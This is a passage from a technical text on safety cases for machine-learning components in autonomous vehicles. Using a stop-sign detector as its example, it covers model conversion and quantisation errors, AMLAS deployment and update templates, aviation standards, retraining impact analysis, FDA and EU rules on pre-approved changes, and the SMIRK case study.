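Some of these failures are easy to miss. *An Empirical Study on Deployment Faults of Deep Learning Based Mobile Applications* (2021) found 147 faults in model conversion, 48.4% of all the faults it identified. In 4.1% of the 147, conversion seemed to succeed but produced an unexpected model, such as one with a different input shape. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) studied converters for ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a widely used file format for trained networks. Crashes made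 up 56% of the failures and wrong models 33%. A wrong model can reach the car because it doesn't stop the delivery as a crash does. These counts probably miss some wrong models, because developers can't report a fault they haven't noticed.

### What 8 bits do to the weights

Training usually stores each weight in 32 bits. Storing it in 8 bits cuts the memory for weights to a quarter, but leaves only 256 possible values. If these are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, the gap between neighbours is 2/255, or about 0.0078. Rounding a weight to the nearest value changes it by at most half a gap, or about 0.0039.

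In a sum of 1,000 weights, each multiplied by an input of size 1, the worst possible error is therefore 1,000 × 0.0039 = 3.9. The stop sign in the earlier example scored 0.3, which gave a confidence of 57%. An error of −3.9 would reduce that confidence to less than 3%, so the bound can't rule out a missed sign.

The bound is too loose to be informative, because it assumes that every weight is wrong by the largest amount and that every error pushes the sum the same way. If the errors are independent and evenly spread over their range, most of them cancel. The standard deviation of the total error is then

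(2/255)/√12 × √1000 ≈ 0.07,

and a change of −0.07 lowers the sign's confidence only from 0.57 to 0.56.

Independence is also only an assumption. If the converter always rounds down, each weight is too low by 0.0039 on average. Inputs that come from a ReLU are never negative, so these errors add up instead of cancelling. If all the inputs are 1, the sum is typically about 3.9 too low, which was previously the worst case. A single unusually large weight can also do harm. If one weight is 8 and the converter widens the range to −8 to 8, the gaps become eight times larger, and weights of 0.04 and 0.05 become the same number.

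A detector calculates a huge number of such sums, and the errors in one layer affect the next. Nobody can reliably work out from the weights alone how many more stop signs the detector will miss as a result, so the team has to measure this on the device.

### The AMLAS deployment argument

In the sixth stage of AMLAS, the team first writes a log of its deployment assumptions about the hardware, the sensors, the supporting software and the model's inputs. For the stop-sign detector, the log might state that the camera supplies 30 frames a second, with colours in the order red, green, blue. The team then compares the real platform with the log and shows that any difference is harmless. Next, it runs integration tests under a plan that gives each test's expected result and explains why the tests are sufficient.

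The template's top claim is that the deployed component satisfies its allocated safety requirements. Three claims support it:

- Differences between the assumed platform and the real one do not compromise the requirements. The evidence is a validation report.
- Integration testing shows that the deployment is good enough. The evidence is the test plan and the results.
- If an assumption fails during operation, the through-life process will manage the failure acceptably.

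For the last claim, Paterson and colleagues describe two kinds of monitoring. Online monitoring checks the running component against its requirements, and the car needs a fallback in case the component fails the check. Offline monitoring looks for wider changes that could make the requirements unsuitable. They suggest using the assumptions log as evidence that the monitoring requirements are complete and correct. But the log can show only that the team monitors the assumptions it wrote down, so if nobody recorded the colour order, probably nobody will check it.

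In Paterson and colleagues' example, the car's computer is the one the team specified, but it needs TensorFlow Lite, a lightweight version of the TensorFlow library the developers used. To use it, the team must run the model through a compiler that stores the weights with less precision. Paterson and colleagues therefore rerun the verification activities on the device to show that the model still meets all three stop-sign requirements.

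The rerun tests export, conversion, compression and compilation together, so it can catch errors that nobody predicted. However, stored test images bypass the camera, so the team also needs tests with the live camera to detect swapped colours. In the original AMLAS manual, Hawkins and colleagues recommend testing on the actual target system, or with hardware in the loop, wherever possible.

The model's errors can also change even when its overall score stays about the same. Suppose the laboratory model finds 960 of 1,000 signs and the device finds 955. The device may miss only five signs that the laboratory model found, or it may miss 25 and find 20 that the laboratory model missed. If most of the 25 were at dusk, compression has created a new weakness. The team should run both versions on the same frames and examine every frame on which they disagree. It should also use the internal test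 data to choose the compression settings, so that the verification data stay independent.

Hawkins and colleagues built this stage around a log of the erroneous inputs and outputs that the team expects, so that engineers can design a safe response to each. The 2025 version replaces this log with the assumptions log. Keeping both would be better, because a detector can still miss signs on a platform that matches every assumption.

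### How close must the copy be?

Aviation engineers would like to avoid repeating every test on the aircraft's computer. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, propose an error budget instead. If the laboratory model beats its requirement by some margin, the device can differ from it slightly and still pass:

error of device ≤ error of laboratory model + largest difference between the two.

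One of their networks estimates a helicopter's weight on a normalised scale. Its average error was 0.053 and the limit was 0.07, which leaves 0.017 for any error added on the device. A stricter accuracy measure left only 0.008. The table shows the largest difference they found over 4,288 samples when running the network in several number formats.

| Format | Largest difference | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
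| 32-bit floating point | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 0.003 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (BF16) | 0.02 | No |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |

FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 keeps fewer significant digits, so the number of bits alone doesn't determine the error. The 14-bit version of a second network, which calculates loads on an aircraft, also failed. No test used 8 bits or fewer. The largest difference found in a sample may be smaller than the largest possible difference, and Valot and colleagues leave a proof of the limit to future work.

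The stop-sign team could use a similar rule:

miss rate on device ≤ miss rate in laboratory + share of sign frames on which the two disagree.

If the laboratory model misses 4% of frames, the two versions may disagree on at most 1%. Testing 299 frames, each showing a different sign, and finding no disagreement would support that limit with 95% confidence, by the earlier calculation for tests without a failure. Valot and colleagues also give a formula for object detectors, which moves the corners of each box by the permitted error and recalculates average precision. The formula does not account for changes in confidence values, so it would not cover a case where compression lowers a box's confidence from 0.51 to 0.49 and the car ignores the sign even though the box fits well.

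A stricter rule requires the device's output to match the laboratory's bit for bit. Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, built nine versions of a weight estimator for two aircraft processors. Eight gave identical outputs on the test data. The ninth differed because it used an instruction that multiplies and adds in one step, and so rounds once instead of twice. With three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 is 0 if the computer first rounds 1.0201 to 1.02, but 0.0001 if it rounds only at the end. Turning off that instruction with a compiler setting made the outputs match.

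In that example, the single rounding gives the more accurate answer. Exact matching lets the team apply its laboratory results to the device, though it doesn't make the model better. An 8-bit detector cannot match its 32-bit original, because compression deliberately changes the weights. The team could compress the model first, verify the compressed version in the laboratory, and require an exact match from then on. Any proofs would also have to be about the compressed version.

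### The aviation standard and the exchange formats

ARP6983/ED-324 is a planned standard for machine learning in aviation from SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The joint committee's August 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), give June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting reports to follow in mid-2027. The first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples before release. It also excludes components whose failure could have effects worse than "major", the middle of aviation's five severity levels.

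The draft places a written model description between training and implementation. This description must define every operation and connection unambiguously, and the software must preserve its meaning (Valot et al., 2025). Engineers then don't have to repeat the design-phase verification on the device, though under AMLAS they do. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) takes the draft to mean that the device should reproduce the model's execution exactly. A more lenient reading allows differences within the error budget.

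A precise description makes it easier to find the cause of a difference, and tests on the device can reveal something the description left out. For a road vehicle, rerunning a few thousand images takes little effort, so there is little reason not to use both.

The description also needs a file format with an exact meaning, which ONNX doesn't yet provide. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), which defines a language for stating the properties that verification tools check, points out that ONNX has no formal semantics, meaning no complete mathematical definition of the computation a file describes. Valot and colleagues note that ONNX records the type of each number but not what happens when a result is too large for that type. In 8-bit arithmetic, for example, 127 + 1 could become −128 or stay at 127, so two devices running the same file could classify the same stop sign differently.

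A working group called SONNX, whose members include Airbus and Thales, is writing a safety-related version of ONNX. In the 2026 conference talk *SONNX*, Jenn describes the aim as meeting industrial and safety needs without departing from the ONNX standard. *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, an offshoot of the project, specifies operations such as addition in words and in mathematics, then proves that a C-level implementation matches the specification. The paper's example network is a logistic regression, far simpler than a detector.

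Valot and colleagues (2026) object that the SONNX format is not widely adopted and that its fixed rules for each operation prevent engineers from optimising the code for their hardware. Critical Software's *Dependable AI* describes using the proven code as a reference for testing faster code, which partly answers the second objection because the car need not run the slow version. Gauffriau and colleagues instead extended a rival format, NNEF, to record how engineers divide a network's calculations among processors, so that a reviewer can trace the optimisation.

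### Timing and memory

A detector fails if its correct answer comes too late. The car that needs 72 of its 80 metres to stop has 0.47 seconds to confirm a sign. At 30 frames a second, the detector gets 14 frames in that time. If the device needs 50 milliseconds per frame, it processes only 20 frames a second, and the detector gets nine.

Suppose the decision component needs eight detections to confirm a sign, and the detector misses the sign in 5% of frames, independently. With 14 frames, the car fails to confirm the sign in time about twice in a million approaches. With nine frames, it fails in about 7% of approaches. The weights and the miss rate per frame are the same in both cases, so a test that only scores individual images would not show the difference.

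Average speed is poor evidence, because a device that usually takes 25 milliseconds may occasionally take 200. The safety case needs the worst-case execution time, the longest the program can take on that hardware. Measurements can only show that the worst case is at least as long as the slowest run so far, so establishing an upper limit requires analysis of the program and the processor. Valot and colleagues measured their weight estimator's speed against a one-millisecond limit but left the worst-case calculation out of the paper. They note that the calculation would need extra margin for the processor's memory cache and for interference between its cores.

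Their estimator does the same amount of work every time, but a detector may do more work when it finds more boxes, because once the network has run, the software usually compares overlapping boxes to remove duplicates. If it compares every pair, 100 boxes need 4,950 comparisons and 1,000 boxes need 499,500. The team should time the detector on crowded streets, with the car's other programs running and the computer hot. Hawkins and colleagues add that the delay in getting the input also counts, particularly if it comes over an external network.

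Memory use needs similar evidence. Ten million weights take up 40 megabytes at 32 bits each and 10 megabytes at 8 bits, and the network also needs space for its intermediate results. A program that requests memory as it runs may run out after hours of driving. Some code generators avoid this problem. *New Open-Source Release* (2026), from the tool vendor emmtrix, states that the company's converter turns ONNX models into C code that never requests memory while running and whose layout is fixed in advance. Engineers can then add up the memory that code needs before release, though they still have to account for everything else on the computer.

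### Is it the approved file?

The AMLAS deployment template has no claim specifically about whether the file in the car is the one the team approved. Evidence for such a claim usually starts with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and finding a different file with the same hash is practically impossible.

Conversion and compression change the file on purpose, so the hash of the original model is not enough to verify the delivered file. For every step, the team should record the hash of the input, the tool's version and settings, and the hash of the output. A reviewer can then follow the chain from the approved model to the file in the car. An inventory of components should list the libraries, the compiler and its options, since a single compiler setting decided whether the outputs matched in the helicopter example.

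Valot and colleagues store a checksum with the weights, and the device checks it at power-on, before running the model. A checksum detects accidental damage, but an attacker who replaces the weights can calculate a new one. A digital signature protects against this because the team signs a hash of the weights with a secret key, and the device uses the matching public key to confirm who signed it. An old model with a known fault would still have a valid signature, so the device should also refuse version numbers lower than the current one.

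The signature has to cover the settings as well as the weights. If someone raises the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.6, the car will ignore a sign detected with a confidence of 0.57, although the network hasn't changed. A signature doesn't show that the file is well formed. According to the security case published by ONNX, loading a model doesn't automatically run the format's own checker, so the team has to run it separately.

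| Delivery claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The delivered model behaves like the approved one | Frame-by-frame comparison, within an error budget or bit for bit | Inputs outside the comparison |
| The device meets the stop-sign requirements | Verification tests rerun on the target hardware; tests with the live camera | Conditions missing from the tests |
| The platform matches the deployment assumptions | Assumptions log; validation report | Assumptions that nobody recorded |
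| The device processes every frame in time | Worst-case analysis; timing in crowded scenes | Interference from other programs |
| The device has enough memory | Fixed memory layout; measured peak use | Memory used by other programs |
| The device runs the approved file | Chain of hashes; signature; version check; inventory | A stolen key; a mistake made before signing |

The team should build and sign the file before it runs the final tests. If it rebuilds the program after testing, perhaps only to remove some debugging code, the compiler may arrange the calculations differently, and the team will have tested a different file from the one installed in cars.

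## What happens to the argument when the model is updated?

Suppose a car from the fleet drives past a stop sign held by a road worker. Investigators find that the detector missed the sign in every frame and that its training set contained hardly any hand-held signs. The developers collect 2,000 images of them and retrain the network. Retraining can change every weight, including those the detector uses to recognise ordinary stop signs. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that evidence for one configuration "cannot be presumed valid after a material change". The developers therefore have to work out which parts of the safety case they can keep.

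### The Adelard change template

Bloomfield and colleagues wrote their change template for when a model is updated. Its three claims are that the agreed changes are adequate, that the team implements and deploys them correctly, and that the organisation can handle change.

To show that the agreed changes are adequate, the team repeats much of the work in the requirements template and assesses how they affect the hazards. A worker can turn a hand-held sign round to let traffic through, so the car needs a rule for moving off again. A worker may also carry the sign back to a van, which could make the car stop for no reason. Bloomfield and colleagues note that a change to an ML component may require extra protection in the guards, but a guard that relies on a map of permanent signs can't help with hand-held ones.

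They also want the team to weigh the risk of updating against the risk of not updating. Suppose the fleet meets 100 hand-held signs a week and misses 30 of them. The retrained detector would miss five, but it might do slightly worse on the 70,000 ordinary stop signs the fleet passes each week. Updating reduces the total number of missed signs if the new version misses fewer than 25 extra ordinary signs a week, or about 3.6 in 10,000. The team can also make waiting safer by keeping the cars away from roadworks until the new version is ready.

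For implementation, the template separates changes to ML components from changes to conventional software, which it assumes existing processes can handle. Bloomfield and colleagues expect ML changes to need additional verification, and they advise the team to identify the necessary evidence before making the change. Otherwise, the team may find that it needs the old model for comparison but didn't keep it. The last step is to update the safety case and approve it.

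The organisation's arrangements have to cover very different timescales. An attack or a failed component needs an immediate response, while new legislation usually leaves time to plan. The arrangements may become outdated, and so may the procedure for revising them. Bloomfield and colleagues recognise that this argument could go on for ever, so they stop after one level.

### Tracing one retraining through the safety case

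The table shows what happens to the main evidence when the team adds hand-held signs. "Rerun" means the team can repeat the same check on the new version. "Void" means the old result no longer counts as direct evidence and the team needs something new.

| Evidence for the old version | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation behind the 80-metre range | Survives | The car's speed and brakes are the same |
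| Hazard analysis for fixed signs | Survives, with additions | Hand-held signs can move and turn |
| Justification that the data requirements were complete | Void | The incident showed that they were not |
| Checks on the old labels | Rerun | Labellers may have ignored hand-held signs, which would teach the network to ignore them too |
| Verification results and fog proofs | Rerun | They describe the old weights |
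| Verification images that developers studied after the incident | Void | The developers may have fitted the new network to them |
| Road trials | Void | The new version has not driven those miles |
| Share of missed signs that the guard catches | Rerun | The new version misses different signs |
| Static analysis of the inference code | Survives if the code and settings are unchanged | An extra type of object could make an array too small |
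| Test of the analysis tool with planted faults | Survives | It does not depend on the network |
| Comparison of the laboratory model with the device | Rerun | Compression affects the new weights differently |

Most of the evidence that is still valid after the update is about the car, the tools and the conventional code. Almost all the evidence about learned behaviour needs new work, even though the developers changed only a small part of the training set.

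The old road trials can still help indirectly. The team could adapt the calculation that Zhao and colleagues use for a car that moves to a new city. The more confident the team is that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, the fewer new trials it needs.

The incident also affects cars still running the old version. Their safety case relied on the claim that the data requirements were complete, which is now known to be false. The duty holders have to decide whether those cars may keep driving near roadworks while the developers work on the update.

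### Finding the affected evidence with a query

A large safety case may contain hundreds of items, and an engineer who checks them by hand can easily overlook one. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) proposes automating part of this impact analysis, the task of finding which claims and evidence a change makes doubtful. Its example is a driverless factory vehicle that uses a camera to decide when to brake. Moving the vehicle to a factory with narrower corridors or faster traffic may invalidate its safety case.

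The team tags each assumption and piece of evidence with terms such as "braking distance" or "false positive" and stores them in a database. Where possible, it also expresses each item as a logical formula or a measurable quantity. When something changes, a query finds the items with the relevant tags, and the tool recalculates their formulas. If an item has become false, the tool marks it in red on a diagram of the safety case.

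For the stop-sign car, one such formula would be

*v*² / (2*a*) ≤ 80,

where *v* is the car's speed and *a* is its braking rate. The formula is true for the car that needs 72 metres to stop and false for the faster one that needs 100, so the tool would catch the mistake of copying the 80-metre range from one to the other.

Cheng and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. If all the evidence is still valid, the engineers only update the stored values, though they may also repeat some tests in case the argument has gaps. If some evidence has become invalid, they try to restore it, for instance by collecting more data. In the third case, the old argument no longer fits. For example, a network that labels every pixel makes different kinds of error from one that draws boxes, so people will probably have to rewrite that part of the safety case.

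The tool can only be as good as its formulas. Cheng and colleagues give an example, which they describe as substantially simplified, in which a false detection makes the factory vehicle stop. In their formula, if the vehicle behind is at least its maximum braking distance away, the gap stays above zero until the front vehicle has stopped. Suppose both travel at 2 metres per second, 2 metres apart. The front one stops in one second, and the rear one can stop within 2 metres once its driver reacts. After one second the gap is 1 metre, so the formula is true. But if the driver takes two seconds to react, the rear vehicle hits the front one half a second later. The formula needs to include reaction time and cover the period until both vehicles have stopped.

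Missing tags are harder to notice, because the query just returns fewer results. A team could test its tags by replaying past changes and checking whether the query finds every claim that engineers later had to revise. Cheng and colleagues built a working prototype but report no such test, and they consider the method especially suitable for early prototyping. The method will also save less work after a retraining than after a change of speed, because a query for "network weights" would return most of the table above.

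### The same score with different mistakes

In the Adelard templates, Bloomfield and colleagues expect regression testing to show that a retrained algorithm has "the same level of performance" as the old one. Equal accuracy is not enough. If both versions get 95% of 10,000 test images right and 300 of their errors are on the same images, the retrained version gets 200 images wrong that the old one got right.

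| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
| Old version wrong | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

The new version corrects 200 of the old errors but fails on 200 images that the old version handled. These new failures may not matter much if they are spread across all conditions. But suppose all of them, and none of the corrections, are among the 400 images taken at dusk, of which the old version got 380 right. The new version gets only 180 right, so accuracy at dusk drops from 95% to 45% while the overall score stays the same.

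The rest of the car may also be less able to handle the new errors. Suppose the guard caught 90% of the old version's 500 errors, so 50 got past it. If it still catches 90% of the 300 shared errors but only half of the 200 new ones, 130 errors get past it. That is more than twice as many, although the detector is as accurate as before.

A retrained detector can become more dangerous even if it ranks every possible box exactly as before. Average precision depends only on the order of the confidence values, so it does not change if retraining lowers them all by 0.1. But a sign whose confidence was 0.57 now has 0.47, which is below the car's threshold of 0.5, so the car ignores it. The team has to test each new version with the threshold the car uses, or choose a new threshold and justify it.

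A regression requirement should therefore limit the number of new failures, overall and in each important group of images. A limit of zero would block almost every retraining, including useful ones. If two equally accurate versions made independent errors, only 25 of the new version's 500 errors would also occur in the old version, and the other 475 would be new failures. A more practical rule is to allow a small number of new failures, have someone examine each one, and accept none in the groups where failures have the most severe consequences, such as signs beside a school.

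### The continuous-evolution pattern

The CSIRO library includes a template for repeated updates. Lee and colleagues start with the claim that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U", where U is a placeholder for the specific update. Three arguments support this claim: the team followed a formal procedure for changes, the new version shows no statistically significant degradation compared with the previous one, and operational measurements stay within limits the team declared beforehand. The evidence must carry timestamps and links to earlier versions so that nobody mistakes a test of an earlier version for a test of the current one.

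The argument about degradation is too lenient as written. Suppose the old version misses 10 of 200 signs in testing, and the new version misses 16 of a different 200. The new version misses 60% more signs, but the difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard. A team could therefore pass this test by using too few images.

Lee and colleagues give a better test in a different pattern, which is for systems that can only be compared with a human or an older system. Developers declare the largest acceptable loss of performance and show with a stated confidence that the true loss is no greater. If both versions miss 5% of signs, developers need about 2,600 signs per version to show with 95% confidence that the new one is at most one percentage point worse. If both versions are tested on the same signs and disagree on 4% of them, as in the table above, about 1,100 signs are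 enough.

Small losses can also add up. If each update is allowed to lower a detector's score by one percentage point, the score can fall from 97% to 92% after five updates without any version failing its comparison with the previous one. The team should therefore compare each version with a fixed baseline as well as with its predecessor, and always with the original safety requirement.

### When a supplier changes the model

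The pattern assumes the team knows when an update happens. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on a supplier's language model, which the supplier may change without notice. The application's owner then can't freeze the configuration described in the safety case the way aircraft manufacturers freeze certified software.

The stop-sign team could face this problem even though its detector runs inside the car. Suppose the team uses a supplier's online model to label new training images, and the supplier releases a version that treats a half-hidden sign as background. The labels would change, and so would the next detector the team trains on them.

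A contract can require the supplier to keep a named version available and give notice before withdrawing it. The team can also send the model a fixed set of images every day and compare the answers with earlier ones. If an update changes 1% of answers, a random set of 299 images has a 95% chance of revealing it. An online model's answers may vary a little between runs, so the team first has to measure this variation. When the answers change by more than that, the team should treat every claim that depends on the supplier's model as unsupported until someone has investigated.

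### Can an update be proved safe in advance?

A network that learns a new task often gets worse at an old one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) propose preventing this by calculating a safe region for the weights before retraining. Any network whose weights stay inside the region is certain to keep a required level of performance on the old task, whatever new data or training method the developers use.

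A toy detector with two weights shows the idea. It reports a stop sign whenever

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ − 1

is positive. One test image has *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 2, and the current weights are *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 0.5, so the score is 1. Now let *w*₁ range from 0.6 to 1.4 and *w*₂ from 0.3 to 0.7. The lowest possible score is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, so every detector in this region recognises the sign. Suppose retraining proposes weights of 0.7 and 0.1, which would give a score of −0.1 and miss the sign. The method moves *w*₂ back to 0.3, the nearest permitted value, and the score becomes 0.3.

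A real calculation does this for many test images at once. It uses the same bound propagation as the proofs about trained networks, but with ranges for weights instead of pixels. An algorithm enlarges the region as long as the worst-case accuracy stays above the required level.

The result describes only the test images, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues subtract a margin to cover other images from the same source:

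guaranteed accuracy = worst-case accuracy on *N* images − √(ln(1/β) / (2*N*)),

where β is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With 10,000 images and a β of 5%, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. To guarantee 95%, every network in the region must therefore get at least 96.2% of the test images right.

The method also limits how many new errors an update can introduce while fixing old ones. If the calculation shows that 9,300 particular test images stay correct throughout the region, no permitted update can fail on any of them. A detector that started with 9,500 correct answers could then have at most 200 new failures on the test set, and the team would know in advance which images to check.

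The guarantee holds only if the original model already meets the requirement, the test images are a random sample from the conditions of use, and those conditions do not change. The test images must also be kept separate from the training images. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ask for held-out data, but their published algorithm uses the same data set for training and for calculating the region, so anyone who copies it should correct this. The guarantee does not cover whether the network will learn its new task.

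That last limitation mattered in one experiment, where a small network that had learned to recognise two handwritten digits had to learn two more without leaving its safe region. Its accuracy on the new digits was only 20%. When the researchers used a few examples of the new digits to decide which weights should have room to change, average accuracy rose to 73%, though results varied widely between runs. The stop-sign team could do the same, because it already has images of hand-held signs.

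The bounds become looser in larger networks, especially for the early layers, which may be allowed almost no change. In an experiment on small photographs, the researchers retrained only the last part of an 18-layer network. For text, they retrained a single layer on top of each of several large language models, which they kept fixed. Both gave useful guarantees, often with little loss of accuracy on the new task, but the researchers did not test an object detector. If the detector's early layers have not learned to distinguish a hand-held sign from a worker's jacket, retraining the last layer may not be enough.

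Training on two digit tasks took about 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training, so computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle for networks small enough to give useful bounds.

### Releasing the new version in stages

Tests can miss a regression, so Bloomfield and colleagues suggest a phased release that starts with a limited number of vehicles. Suppose the new version fails at one ordinary sign in 1,000, and the team needs two days to investigate a failure and withdraw the update. If the whole fleet has the new version and passes 10,000 signs a day, about 20 more failures happen during those two days. If only 1% of the vehicles have it, the expected number is 0.2. But the first failure then takes ten days to appear, on average, so a first week without failures is only weak evidence that the update has no regression.

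During the release, the fleet runs a mix of versions, and the team has to show that they can interact safely, because problems can arise even if each version passed its own tests. Suppose the cars share a map and delete a stop sign from it when ten cars in a row fail to detect the sign. If the old version can't recognise a worn sign, ten cars running that version could delete it, and the guard in a car running the new version would no longer check for a sign there.

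When a fleet runs mixed versions, its average failure rate can also hide a problem with one of them. Suppose 90% of the cars run the old version and fail to confirm one sign in 10,000, while the other 10% run the new version and fail to confirm 11. The average is two in 10,000, which is exactly the limit used earlier, although the new version's rate is more than five times that limit. Every record must therefore include the version that was running, and the team must analyse each version separately.

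The team also needs a way to return to an earlier model. Lee and colleagues include rollback controls in their argument about the update process. Rollback can conflict with a security measure from delivery, where the device rejects any version number lower than its current one. The team can resolve the conflict by signing the old model again under a new, higher number, but it should test this before an emergency.

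### Changes that regulators approve in advance

Rules in the United States and the European Union allow some changes to AI systems without a new approval each time. The American rules cover medical devices, and the EU's AI Act leaves cars mainly to separate vehicle-approval law, so neither would directly settle the stop-sign example. They still show what a regulator might ask of a team that wants to update its model regularly.

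The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a predetermined change control plan, which it reviews together with the device. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without a new marketing submission for each one. In its earlier text of the guidance, the FDA (2024) named three parts:

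- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer plans.
- The modification protocol explains how it will develop, test and introduce them.
- The impact assessment weighs their benefits and risks, and describes how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

According to the National Law Review, the guidance also covers changes that software makes automatically. A comparable plan for the stop-sign detector might allow four retrainings a year on new images of existing sign types, with no change to the network's layers, and limit the number of new failures. Hand-held signs would be outside that plan unless the team had anticipated them.

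The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) states that changes outside an authorised plan, or departures from the plan's protocol, require a new submission. The FDA must also review changes to the plan itself, according to the regulatory affairs society RAPS (2024). The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) warns that a manufacturer who fails to follow its plan may be selling an "adulterated" or "misbranded" device, which breaches US law.

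Ballard Spahr also describes a rule that limits the gradual decline discussed above. Many manufacturers obtain clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, they must compare the new device with the version from before those changes. A changed version can be used for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it separately.

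Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that a modification is substantial if the initial assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, the Act exempts changes that the provider defined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation. Under EU guidance on product rules, manufacturers need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect, so a good impact analysis can reduce retesting.

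It is still unclear when an update counts as a substantial modification. Schnurr considers a recruitment system whose owner periodically retrains it on the last twelve months of applications, which may slightly change its performance for different groups. In another version of the example, the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model, which changes the system's accuracy significantly. Whether either update is a substantial modification depends largely on what the first assessment anticipated. A provider therefore has a reason to describe future changes broadly, but the broader the description, the less a reviewer can know about the system that will eventually be used.

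Article 96 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which were still in preparation when Schnurr wrote in June 2026. The rules for high-risk systems have also been delayed. The law firm Arthur Cox gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for listed uses such as recruitment.

Approving each system's changes separately can miss dangers that arise from how the systems interact. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set the threshold for alarms on the ward. An update makes the risk estimates more accurate for elderly patients and stays within its approved plan. But the alarm system was tested with the old estimates, so it may now perform worse even though it has not changed. A retrained stop-sign detector could affect the car's decision component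 in the same way, so the plan for updating the detector should include tests of the whole car.

### Monitoring and the pace of change

A team can learn from several sources that a change is necessary. Cheng and colleagues list incident reports, new regulations, changes to the site and warnings from the vehicle, such as those about near-collisions or unfamiliar images. Bloomfield and colleagues add regular reviews of the hazard log to check whether hazards are as rare as assumed in the safety case.

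For measurements, the team has to decide what result should trigger an investigation. Suppose a fleet passes 10,000 mapped stop signs a day and is allowed an average of two failures a day to confirm a sign. If failures are independent, a fleet exactly at that limit will have six or more on about one day in 60 by chance, so an alert at six would give a false alarm roughly every two months. If the true failure rate tripled, each day would have a 55% chance of triggering the alert, so the team would probably find out within three days.

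An alert does not always mean that the network needs retraining. If six failures on one day all happened at a single sign behind an overgrown branch, the right response would be to cut the branch. The network can also fail without triggering an alert. For example, a log based on a map of permanent signs would not have recorded the hand-held sign that the car drove past.

Frequent updates create a different problem because each version needs its own evidence. To support a limit of two unconfirmed signs in 10,000, a version has to process about 15,000 different signs without a failure. If a tenth of the fleet runs the new version and those cars together pass 1,000 signs a day, the test takes at least 15 days, and longer if they keep passing the same signs. A team that releases a new version every week would replace each one before finishing its test.

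Frequent releases also give substandard versions more chances to pass by luck, as testing many candidates does during training. If each substandard version has a 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 46% for 12 monthly versions and 93% for 52 weekly versions. The team also has to replace its verification images more often.

Bloomfield and colleagues list changes "too frequent" for the framework as a defeater. As remedies, they suggest running the component under guards that continually monitor its performance, and defining acceptable regions of change for its parameters. The safe regions that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues calculate are a mathematical form of the second remedy, available so far only for small networks or the last layers of larger ones. The safety case for a full-sized detector with weekly updates would therefore have to rely mainly on the guards.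 If the guards stay the same from week to week, the team can accumulate evidence about them, but it must still measure how many of each new detector's misses they catch.

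## What happened when the templates were tried?

The most detailed public trial of AMLAS applied it to SMIRK, a system that brakes a car when it is about to hit a pedestrian. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes how a group of Swedish research institutes and engineering firms built SMIRK's ML component and produced all 34 items required by the original AMLAS manual. They published the code, the safety argument and 185 gigabytes of images. They believe this is the first complete application of AMLAS by people who did not invent it, although the inventors gave the team a workshop. Readers can check the published evidence against the claims, and in a few places the evidence does not support them.

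### SMIRK's task and its limits

SMIRK exists only in a commercial driving simulator. A radar detects objects ahead and calculates the time until a collision. When that time drops below four seconds, a version of YOLO looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image. If it finds one, a guard checks whether the object resembles the pedestrians in the training images. The guard uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests that the object is unlike those in the training images. A few simple rules also reject implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in midair. The car brakes only if the detection passes these checks, and always at full power.

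The hazard analysis found that the component could cause harm in two ways, by missing a pedestrian or by braking for something else, which the team calls ghost braking. The driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian but can do almost nothing about ghost braking. SMIRK therefore leaves the braking to the driver when the guard rejects an object.

The team kept the operating conditions as simple as possible. The car drives on a single-lane country road in clear daylight at no more than 70 km/h. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed. Borg and colleagues report that the safety case was still large.

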